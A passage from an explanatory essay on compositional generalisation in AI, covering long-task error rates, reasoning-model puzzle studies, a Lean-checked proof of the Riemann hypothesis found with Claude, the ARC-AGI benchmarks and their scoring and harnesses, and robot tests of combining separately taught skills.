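and over many steps it settles at c / (c + ε). With an error rate of 1% and no recovery, success becomes vanishingly unlikely. With the same error rate and a 9% chance of recovery at each step, the chance of being on track levels off at 90%, however long the task is.

Dziri and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and conclude that language models will almost certainly fail on long enough problems. That conclusion assumes c is tiny, which is reasonable if a model can recover from an error only by luck. A model that rereads its work, tests a program or notices an impossible result can have a much higher c, and we can then infer little from the bound about whether it will fail.

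### Four puzzles from Apple

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested models that reason before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on long puzzles. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to swap two rows of checkers, rearrange stacks of blocks, and get pairs of actors and agents across a river without leaving an actor with another actor's agent unless their own agent was there too. Each puzzle came in many sizes, and a program checked every move.

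The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse, the models started to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, made no real difference.

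A sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model reasons differently at that puzzle size. Each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move stays constant, the chance of success is roughly squared. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight discs, so a constant error rate predicts about 3% with nine. That drop would look like a collapse on a graph, and Shojaee and colleagues reported that the model collapsed at nine discs.

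Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude made more than 100 correct moves on a ten-disc puzzle but fewer than 50 on one with twelve discs, though a constant rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both. It almost always solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet it failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. If so, a model's success depends more on how many similar puzzles it was trained on than on the number of moves.

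### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the right move is always easy to work out, so even a long solution requires little planning. Other puzzles require searching through many possible moves.

The *Comment* also objects that the test required models to write out every move. The full solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, while Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000. When the *Comment* instead asked for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

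Output limits can't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. A solution for eight discs takes only 255 moves, and models typically made their first mistake around the 40th. The revised version of Shojaee and colleagues' study leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs, but the collapse remains. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the recursive solution is in many textbooks and a model may have memorised it. Together, the two experiments suggest that the models could reproduce the method but couldn't carry it out reliably over many moves.

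Critics were right that some of the river puzzles can't be solved. With six or more pairs, nobody can get everyone across in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues now exclude these puzzles and point out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs.

They also tested whether randomness in how models choose each word caused the errors. When they removed it, DeepSeek-R1 failed slightly earlier, at eight discs instead of nine. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model without randomness can still make the wrong move in one position out of a hundred.

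### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes over a million moves. Each call to the model works out only one move. The system makes several calls for each move and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of any other. It also discards answers that show signs of being unreliable.

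Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Then

probability that the wrong answer wins = 1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ).

If p is 99%, a single answer is wrong once in 100 times. If an answer must lead by four votes to win, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million times. That gives a 99% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If the model usually gives the same wrong answer in some position, more votes make that mistake more likely.

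Isolating each step also keeps earlier mistakes out of the model's input. *LEAD* (2026) describes this advantage for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle. But a model given only the current position can't detect whether an earlier move was wrong.

The million-move result shows that a model can complete a very long task if it is reliable enough at each step and something catches the errors. It is weaker evidence of compositional generalisation, because the researchers divided the task into moves and the software around the model (the harness) combined the answers. As with the prompts that solved SCAN by splitting up each command, the model didn't have to discover the structure of the task.

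### Proofs that a program can check

Research mathematics is a harder test because nobody can supply the steps in advance. It also allows very strict checking. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and earlier results.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and wrote all of them in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In October it released solutions to many open problems in mathematics, including 90 of the top 500, according to the newsletter thezvi. The average budget was about three hours of computing per problem. If OpenAI attempted all 500, its success rate was 18%.

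On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, have a real part of ½. The zeros are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper.

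A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent checkers had accepted it. Lean is software and could have bugs, but separately written checkers are unlikely to share them.

A valid proof could still prove the wrong statement or rest on a hidden assumption. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that mathematicians ruled out both possibilities. The theorem matches the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that formal statement the year before, so nobody could have adapted it to suit the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems use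 only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

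The length of the proof does not measure how reliably Claude reasons unaided, because Lean lets a model detect a faulty step and replace it, giving it a very high chance of recovering from errors. Without feedback, a model that made an error in one line in a million would have about a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million lines without an error. Much of the code also proved unnecessary. Alpöge wrote that it "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines.

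### How new are the ideas?

Lean can reject a false step, but it doesn't show which of countless valid steps lead towards the goal. Alpöge and Claude had to find those steps. They can't have copied the whole proof from Claude's training data if, as mathematicians believe, nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The result is therefore strong evidence that language models can do more than reproduce complete solutions they have already seen.

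The kernel accepts any correct proof, so its acceptance doesn't show whether the individual ideas are new. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists determinants and theta lifts, which are existing mathematical tools, among the steps in Alpöge's account, and says that Claude suggested how long a chain of theta lifts should be. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough on 15 November came from combining several methods, and Claude proposed important ideas for combining them.

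If this account is right, the proof is a case of compositional generalisation in research, because it solves a famous problem by combining familiar methods in a new way. The problem would then differ from the transformative problems in *OMEGA*, which need a method the model hasn't practised. But the account comes from an Anthropic employee who says he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics involved. He also chose the direction of the work, so the combination wasn't Claude's alone.

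Other recent results have a similar history. Anthropic presented an earlier result by Claude on the zeta function as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas. *Computational Complexity* notes that Alpöge's earlier work with Tristan Buckmaster on fluid equations followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

The size of the familiar pieces therefore matters. Dziri and colleagues found that models did well when large parts of a calculation had occurred in training. Any proof consists of familiar pieces if it is divided finely enough, since each line applies a standard rule, so the more interesting question is how many of the larger steps, such as the main lemmas, were already in the literature, and how unusual it was to connect them. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods, and the 76,000-line version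 should make it easier for specialists to trace each lemma to earlier work, although only Anthropic can check what was in Claude's training data.

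## Learning unfamiliar tasks on the spot: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Outsiders can't tell how much of a proof a model had to work out for itself. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid this problem with puzzles that need almost no prior knowledge and share no solution method. He introduced them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argues that researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns rather than how well it performs.

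His reason is that developers can use unlimited training data, or enough built-in knowledge, to make a system do well at any number of tasks, and it may still fail at anything else. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (the data or practice it gets) and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They have the same skill, but the first learned far more efficiently. If programmers had given the first program a strategy in advance, its fast learning would no longer count in its favour.

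*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about this definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. The definition is still useful here because it concerns how systems handle tasks that their developers did not anticipate or prepare them for.

### A grid puzzle

Chollet's puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects stay in one piece. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. The invented example below uses letters for colours (green, red, blue, yellow and pink) and dots for empty cells.

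| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| · G · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · | G · · G |
| · · · · | · · · · | · · R · | · · · · | · · · · |
| · · · · | · B · · | · · · · | · · Y · | R · · · |
| B B B B | B B B B | Y Y Y Y | Y Y Y Y | P P P P |

The first example fits the rule "move down two rows and turn blue". The second rules this out, because the red square moves down only one row and turns yellow. In both, the square falls to the floor and takes the floor's colour. In the test, two squares share the first column. Someone who thinks of the squares as solid objects will stack them, so the answer has pink squares in the second and third rows of that column and one in the third row of the last column.

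Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't help with the next. But ideas such as falling, stacking and recolouring can recur in other combinations, so the puzzles partly test compositional generalisation.

### Test-time training and reasoning models

In 2020, 913 teams entered a competition on these puzzles. The winner solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and Mike Knoop started the foundation, a non-profit, to run the benchmarks and their competitions. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores stayed below 20% until 2024, although language models grew enormously in those years.

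Two methods that let a system adapt to each puzzle then raised the scores. One was test-time training, which briefly trains a network on practice pairs made from the puzzle's examples before it answers. For the puzzle above, a program could make many such pairs by rotating, mirroring and recolouring the two examples. The network's weights therefore change for each puzzle, unlike those of MLC, the meta-learning network from the SCAN experiments. An entry that used test-time training in the foundation's 2024 competition reached 53.5% on the private test.

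The other was the reasoning model, which can use its chain of thought to propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called for everyone to update their intuitions about AI. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on most of the public training puzzles, so the model knew the format, but the test puzzles were new.

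These results count against the view that scaling up pretraining is enough for generalisation. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that even the language models of March 2026 do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without reasoning or some other adaptation at test time. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) made the broader claim that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its puzzles require several rules or steps at once. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* gives the average human score as 60%. The best entry in the 2025 competition, from a team at NVIDIA, reached 24% with a small model, artificially generated puzzles and test-time training. Larger commercial models later passed the human average, though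 *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cautions that the human testers weren't a representative sample.

By then the foundation suspected that models had become familiar with the puzzle format through training. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as arrays of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colour codes for ARC puzzles. A developer can exploit such familiarity without access to the private puzzles, by generating millions of similar ones and training a model on the solutions that pass a check, until most "new" puzzles resemble something in the training data. The colour codes show that the model had been exposed to the format, but not how much of its score came from that exposure.

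### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with games. An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing moves until the player acts. The player has up to five keys and an undo action, and may be able to click on a cell. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

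For example, a game might show a small orange block in a maze, with a pattern in the corner of the screen and a similar pattern inside a box. The player presses a key and the block moves up. After some wandering, the block crosses a white tile and the pattern in the corner rotates 90 degrees. Touching the box does nothing. The player guesses that the patterns must match, crosses the white tile twice more, touches the box again and finishes the level. The next level might add a second tile that changes the pattern's colour.

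This invented game follows the foundation's design rules. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. No game contains letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate programs.

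The benchmark has 135 games, 25 of them public. The foundation tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 55 and keeps another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. This is what the foundation means by saying that people can solve 100% of the games. Individual players often failed. According to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players reached the end in 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

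### Scoring by number of actions

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person took on first playing the same level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

At launch the maximum was 1. If the human count is 10 actions, a system that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model at five times the human count, so solutions that need more actions score nothing. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can think for any length of time between them.

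Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that matches the human number of actions on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice the human number of actions on each scores 25%, so a low score can result from slow play as well as from unfinished levels.

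The launch version took its human action count from the second-best tester on each level. In *ARC-AGI-3*, lairv's Hacker News thread, a commenter relayed objections from X user scaling01, who pointed out that this standard was far above an average player's performance and that squaring the ratio of action counts widened the gap. If a typical player needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best tester, they score only 44%.

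ARC Prize changed the rule in April. The human count is now the median among testers who finished the level, so it depends less on one lucky run. A system can also earn extra credit for using fewer actions than the human count. The documentation gives the new maximum for a level as 1.15, although the paper's formula squares that number and would allow 1.32. Extra credit on one level can now offset lost credit on another, but no game can score more than 100%. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

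The revised baseline still leaves out everyone who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. *momom2's shortform* adds that, with so few testers, the human count may be close to the best possible in one game and far from it in another. A score of 100% thus means matching a typical successful player, and most people would score well below it.

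### The rise in 2026

The table shows results on the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
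| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A simple program had done better than the March models on an easier preview of the benchmark. In summer 2025, a small image-processing network scored 12.58% on three hidden games, mostly by trying a great many actions. It learned during play, through reinforcement learning, to predict which actions would change the screen.

The first large models to attempt the full benchmark often misunderstood the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes 160 attempts by two models that both scored below 0.5%. In one recurring error, the models mistook a new game for a familiar one. Models typically fail this way outside the training distribution, applying a rule that worked in a similar-looking case.

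### What a model remembers between moves

The harness around the model had a large effect on these scores. OpenAI examined the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, and found that it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game from scratch each time.

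The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 screens fit within that limit. On a long level, the model would lose the early moves in which it had discovered the rules.

OpenAI built a version that kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that this is a fairer test because it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products retain that reasoning.

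The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. This doesn't establish that GPT-5.6 Sol was better, because OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games and a different harness. Chollet told the outlet that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he finds this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

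ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore gives scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations. The table compares Astra's scores with each harness at four reasoning levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
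|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scores about the same at every reasoning setting when its earlier reasoning is preserved. When it isn't, more reasoning per move raises the score a great deal, perhaps because the model has to work out again what it had already worked out. More reasoning also lowers the total cost, because Astra finishes in fewer moves.

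A Hacker News commenter, intenex, objected to OpenAI's chart of these results. The chart showed Astra's score with preserved reasoning next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI estimated that Sol would score about 30% under the same conditions. By that estimate, Astra leads Sol by about 70 points, rather than the 92 shown in the chart. The Standard harness is the better guide to progress since March, because models had no such help with memory then.

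Preserving a model's reasoning is arguably not outside help, since people also remember their own plans while playing. The two settings contain no information about the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University built while studying a few public games. That harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation mainly warns about strategies that people have written into harnesses, and the Provider Adapter contains none.

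### Astra's notes on the rules

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It attributes this partly to how Astra described the games, writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play and plan moves.

In the maze game above, such a note might be "white tile turns key 90°; box opens if key = lock; need 3 turns". This one line replaces dozens of screens. Recording each rule separately also makes later levels easier, because the player can combine the old rules with a new one, such as a tile that changes the colour. Redhardt and colleagues had to search a network's hidden activity for signs of separate components. Here the model writes some of them down, although its notes may not contain everything that determines the model's next move.

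Written rules can also help other models. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 that finished all 183 levels of the public games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from another developer, scored 96.4% using those manuals. The second model was following instructions instead of discovering the rules, so its score is weak evidence that it can learn on the spot, though it shows that the manuals contained most of what a player needs to know. The foundation doesn't count results on public games as evidence of general ability, since a program that replays recorded human moves can score 100%.

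### The 2026 competition and newer models

The foundation's annual competition tests systems under much tighter limits on computing power, and winners have to publish their code. The 2026 edition offers $2 million in prizes across ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs, which also built the winning network in the 2025 preview, won the first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 with a system called The Duck. Another of the three prize-winning entries showed the game screens as images to Gemma-4-31B, an open model, and kept a record of its reflections. The entry also included ways to generate and compare several possible moves, but ARC Prize notes that the best-scoring run used none of these. The entry's author found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

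In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger combined program search with the winning network from 2025 and reached 31.5% on ARC-AGI-2. A paper on a small recursive network won the 2025 best-paper prize.

Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, so they can do little to distinguish later models. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of model ability. In early December, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest frontier model, was more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful. If that is right, progress on reasoning tests may not carry over to everyday work.

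### Learning during the game or training on similar games

Astra could have scored well because it can learn an unfamiliar game as it plays, or because its training included many games of this kind. The effect of memory is good evidence that it learns during play. A model that already knew each game's rules would gain little from remembering its earlier reasoning, yet preserving that reasoning raised Astra's score by 36 to 60 points, depending on the setting. The games were also private, and their designers tried to make them different from one another and from the public games.

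This doesn't rule out extensive practice on similar games. Developers have had public examples since the 2025 preview and can use a program to generate more. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that reasoning models do best when the base model knows a domain well and the domain gives exact feedback about success. A game with a clear win condition gives that feedback, so it is well suited to RL. The paper also warns that training on many imitation games could raise scores without making a model more generally capable. Although the foundation can refuse to use a harness with built-in strategies, it can't inspect what a company trained its model on.

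OpenAI points to GPT-5.6 Sol's success in other games, including a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. This makes it less likely that the model was narrowly adapted to ARC-AGI-3. But the game is a sequel, and the web has plenty of advice about the original, so it isn't a clean test of how the model handles unfamiliar tasks.

Both explanations are probably correct to some degree. Practice on many games could teach a model to test one action at a time, look for a goal and write down rules, but it would still have to learn each new game by playing it. MLC showed the same combination on a much smaller scale with its invented languages. The private games show that Astra can handle new rules within one format. They don't show whether it would learn as quickly in a format nobody could have trained it for, and neither would a fresh set of similar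 games.

The score also omits part of Chollet's definition, because it counts a system's actions during the test but not its earlier experience. A person and a model that each need 20 moves get the same score, even if the model has practised on a million games. Comparing their intelligence in Chollet's sense would require knowing how much relevant practice each had, and outsiders don't know this for commercial models. Human testers were also cheaper. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its testers less than $20.

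In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). The foundation reserves that term for a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves. Its president, Greg Kamradt, is more enthusiastic in a statement on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, where he describes a step change in how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments.

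Critics disagree about whether the foundation asks too much or too little. According to intenex, a near-perfect score on this benchmark amounts to AGI, whichever harness produced it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that a test built from one kind of abstract puzzle may measure skill at that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. The rapid rise in scores strengthens this second objection. If a model can go from failing almost every game to beating most people in six months, while robots and office software improve much more slowly, the games were measuring something narrower than the ability to learn any skill.

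## Robots asked to combine skills they were taught separately

A robot faces something like SCAN's "jump" test when someone asks it to do a familiar action with a different object or in a different place. Most recent work on this problem uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text from the web, then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering robots through tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe this training as a search for the network π that maximises

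the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the demonstrations,

where o is the input from the cameras and joint sensors, ℓ is the instruction, and a is the next short stretch of movement. In π0.5, a VLA from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, each stretch lasts one second and consists of 50 commands, each with 18 or 19 numbers for the arms, grippers and wheeled base. The objective rewards accurate imitation, so it gives the network no direct reason to learn skills in a form that it can recombine.

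Coverage is a harder problem for robots than for language models. The web's text already existed, but someone has to record each robot demonstration for training. A hundred objects and a hundred places to put them make 10,000 simple tasks. At 50 one-minute demonstrations per task, recording them all would take more than 8,000 hours. By comparison, π0.5's training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots working in homes. Recordings from one robot may also suit another poorly, because different arms need different commands to make the same movement.

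### An apple and a drawer

Suppose a one-armed robot has learned to pick up an apple in a dining room and to open a drawer in a kitchen. The apple is now on the kitchen counter, and someone tells the robot to put it in the drawer.

The robot may fail to use the instruction. It opened the drawer in every kitchen demonstration, so seeing the kitchen was enough to predict the right movements, and it may now open the drawer and stop. It may also choose the skills in the wrong order, since if it picks up the apple first, it has no free hand for the drawer handle.

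Even if the robot performs the skills in the right order, the second starts from an unfamiliar state. After the drawer is opened, the arm is low and stretched out, with the gripper around the handle. In the apple demonstrations, the arm started from a resting position with nothing in the way. The robot must also release the apple inside the drawer, which neither set of demonstrations included. Unless it has learned to do this elsewhere, the task requires a new skill as well as a new combination.

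### Familiar objects in new places

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, tested whether VLAs could combine a familiar object with a familiar destination. They used LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks set in the same scene, from the simulated tabletop benchmark LIBERO. Six of the tasks involve putting an object somewhere. The demonstrations include putting a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove, for example, but never the bottle on the stove. Yang and colleagues made five new tasks from such missing pairs and tested public versions of four VLAs on them, all of which others had fine-tuned on LIBERO.

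| Model | Success on six demonstrated tasks | Success on five new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% |

In many of the failures, the robot performed a familiar task instead of the one requested. When told to put the bottle on the stove, π0.5 sometimes put it on the rack. In 38.4% of its trials on new combinations, it completed a demonstrated task with the right object but the wrong destination. When given an empty instruction, it turned on the stove in one trial and put the bowl on the plate in another. Yang and colleagues attribute such errors to a "vision shortcut", in which the model relies on the images instead of the instruction. They acknowledge that other causes may contribute, since some trials failed earlier, for instance when the robot never grasped the object.

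Other researchers report similar failures. In *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models*, Peng and Lu (2026), whom Yang and colleagues cite, describe VLAs that overfit to demonstrated patterns and can't handle new combinations of the same sub-skills. They propose generating extra demonstrations from existing ones. Yang and colleagues also cite SkillNet, by Senwei Xie and colleagues, as evidence of the problem. *AC-VLA* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to overfitting to whole instructions, together with a visual shortcut.

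### Borrowing actions from another demonstration

Yang and colleagues then built a simpler test with four cubes and four plates in matching colours. The training set had 50 demonstrations of each same-colour pair, such as the blue cube on the blue plate, and the test used the other 12 pairs. The test is severe because each cube appears with only one plate in training, so the demonstrations are consistent both with choosing the plate named in the instruction and with choosing the plate that matches the cube. Once the robot is holding a cube, the image alone is enough to predict the rest of any training example.

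The CRAFT training method changes the instruction while keeping the image. For example, it takes an image of the robot carrying the blue cube to the blue plate and changes the instruction to name the green plate. No demonstration shows what the robot should do next, but other recordings show it carrying a green cube to the green plate.

The blue recording contains no movements towards the green plate, and CRAFT can't copy them from the green recording because those start from a different position. The network produces one internal summary of the skill it needs, using the image and instruction, and another of the physical situation, using only the image. CRAFT combines the skill summary from the edited blue example with the situation summary from the green recording, and trains the network to predict the green recording's movements from the two. If the skill summary still indicates the blue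 plate, the prediction will be wrong, so the network learns to represent "place on the green plate" independently of the cube it is holding.

CRAFT also includes changes that should not affect the current movement, such as naming a different plate while the robot is still reaching for the blue cube. With π0.5, training only on changes that alter the current skill gave 14.7% success on new pairs, training only on changes that leave it the same gave 0.4%, and training on both gave 84.2%.

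The table compares CRAFT's success on the 12 new pairs with that of five alternatives.

| Training method | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model | 8.4% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Fine-tuning the vision-language part through a small set of added weights | 46.3% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Keeping the vision-language part fixed | 21.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Giving the instruction more influence (CAG-VA) | 66.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
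| Training on separate skills and running them in sequence | 25.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |
| CRAFT | 84.2% | 64.3% | 72.1% |

When the task also required pressing a button after placing the cube, CRAFT's success on new combinations fell to between 31.9% and 62.6%, while the best alternative reached 21.8% with π0.5 and about 2% with the other two models. On a real robot, ordinary fine-tuning of π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 trials with new pairs, and CRAFT succeeded in 43. Each method succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with demonstrated pairs.

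CRAFT shows that existing demonstrations can teach more combinations than they contain, but the researchers supplied much of the structure. They specified which colours were interchangeable and kept the order of operations fixed, much as Lake and Baroni chose which words to shuffle in SCAN. The grid has only 16 pairs, and the edited instructions name the missing ones, so the network trains with the instructions used in the test, though without seeing them demonstrated.

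### When one skill starts where another ended

This test involves fairly easy transitions, because lifting a cube leaves the arm in a similar position whichever plate comes next. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harder transitions in *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*. They trained VLAs on 50 separate skills in their simulated benchmark, RoboCombine, and tested them on 19 new sequences of two skills.

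To find out why the models failed, the researchers gave them increasing amounts of help. Motus, the best of four models, completed 10.0% of the sequences when it received the whole instruction at once, and 17.4% when it received the skills one at a time in the right order. When the researchers also told it when to switch skills, it completed 19.7%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. With the same help, π0.5 completed only 1.6%. Most failures therefore remained even after errors of order and timing were removed.

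Zhang and colleagues call the main remaining problem the "start state gap". They tested several remedies on a base VLA, again supplying the order and timing.

| Remedy | Both skills completed | Second skill completed, given success on the first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Training from randomly altered starting states | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Returning the arm to its usual position between skills | 9.5% | 29.8% |
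| Training from states taken from late in other demonstrations | 18.2% | 39.9% |

The untreated model completed the first skill in about 35% of trials (the first column divided by the second). If the second skill had been equally reliable, the model would have completed about 12% of the sequences instead of 2.6%. The transition therefore accounts for much of the failure, but the individual skills were also weak. The last remedy is also a form of coverage because it adds practice from more starting states, but it needs no demonstrations of whole sequences.

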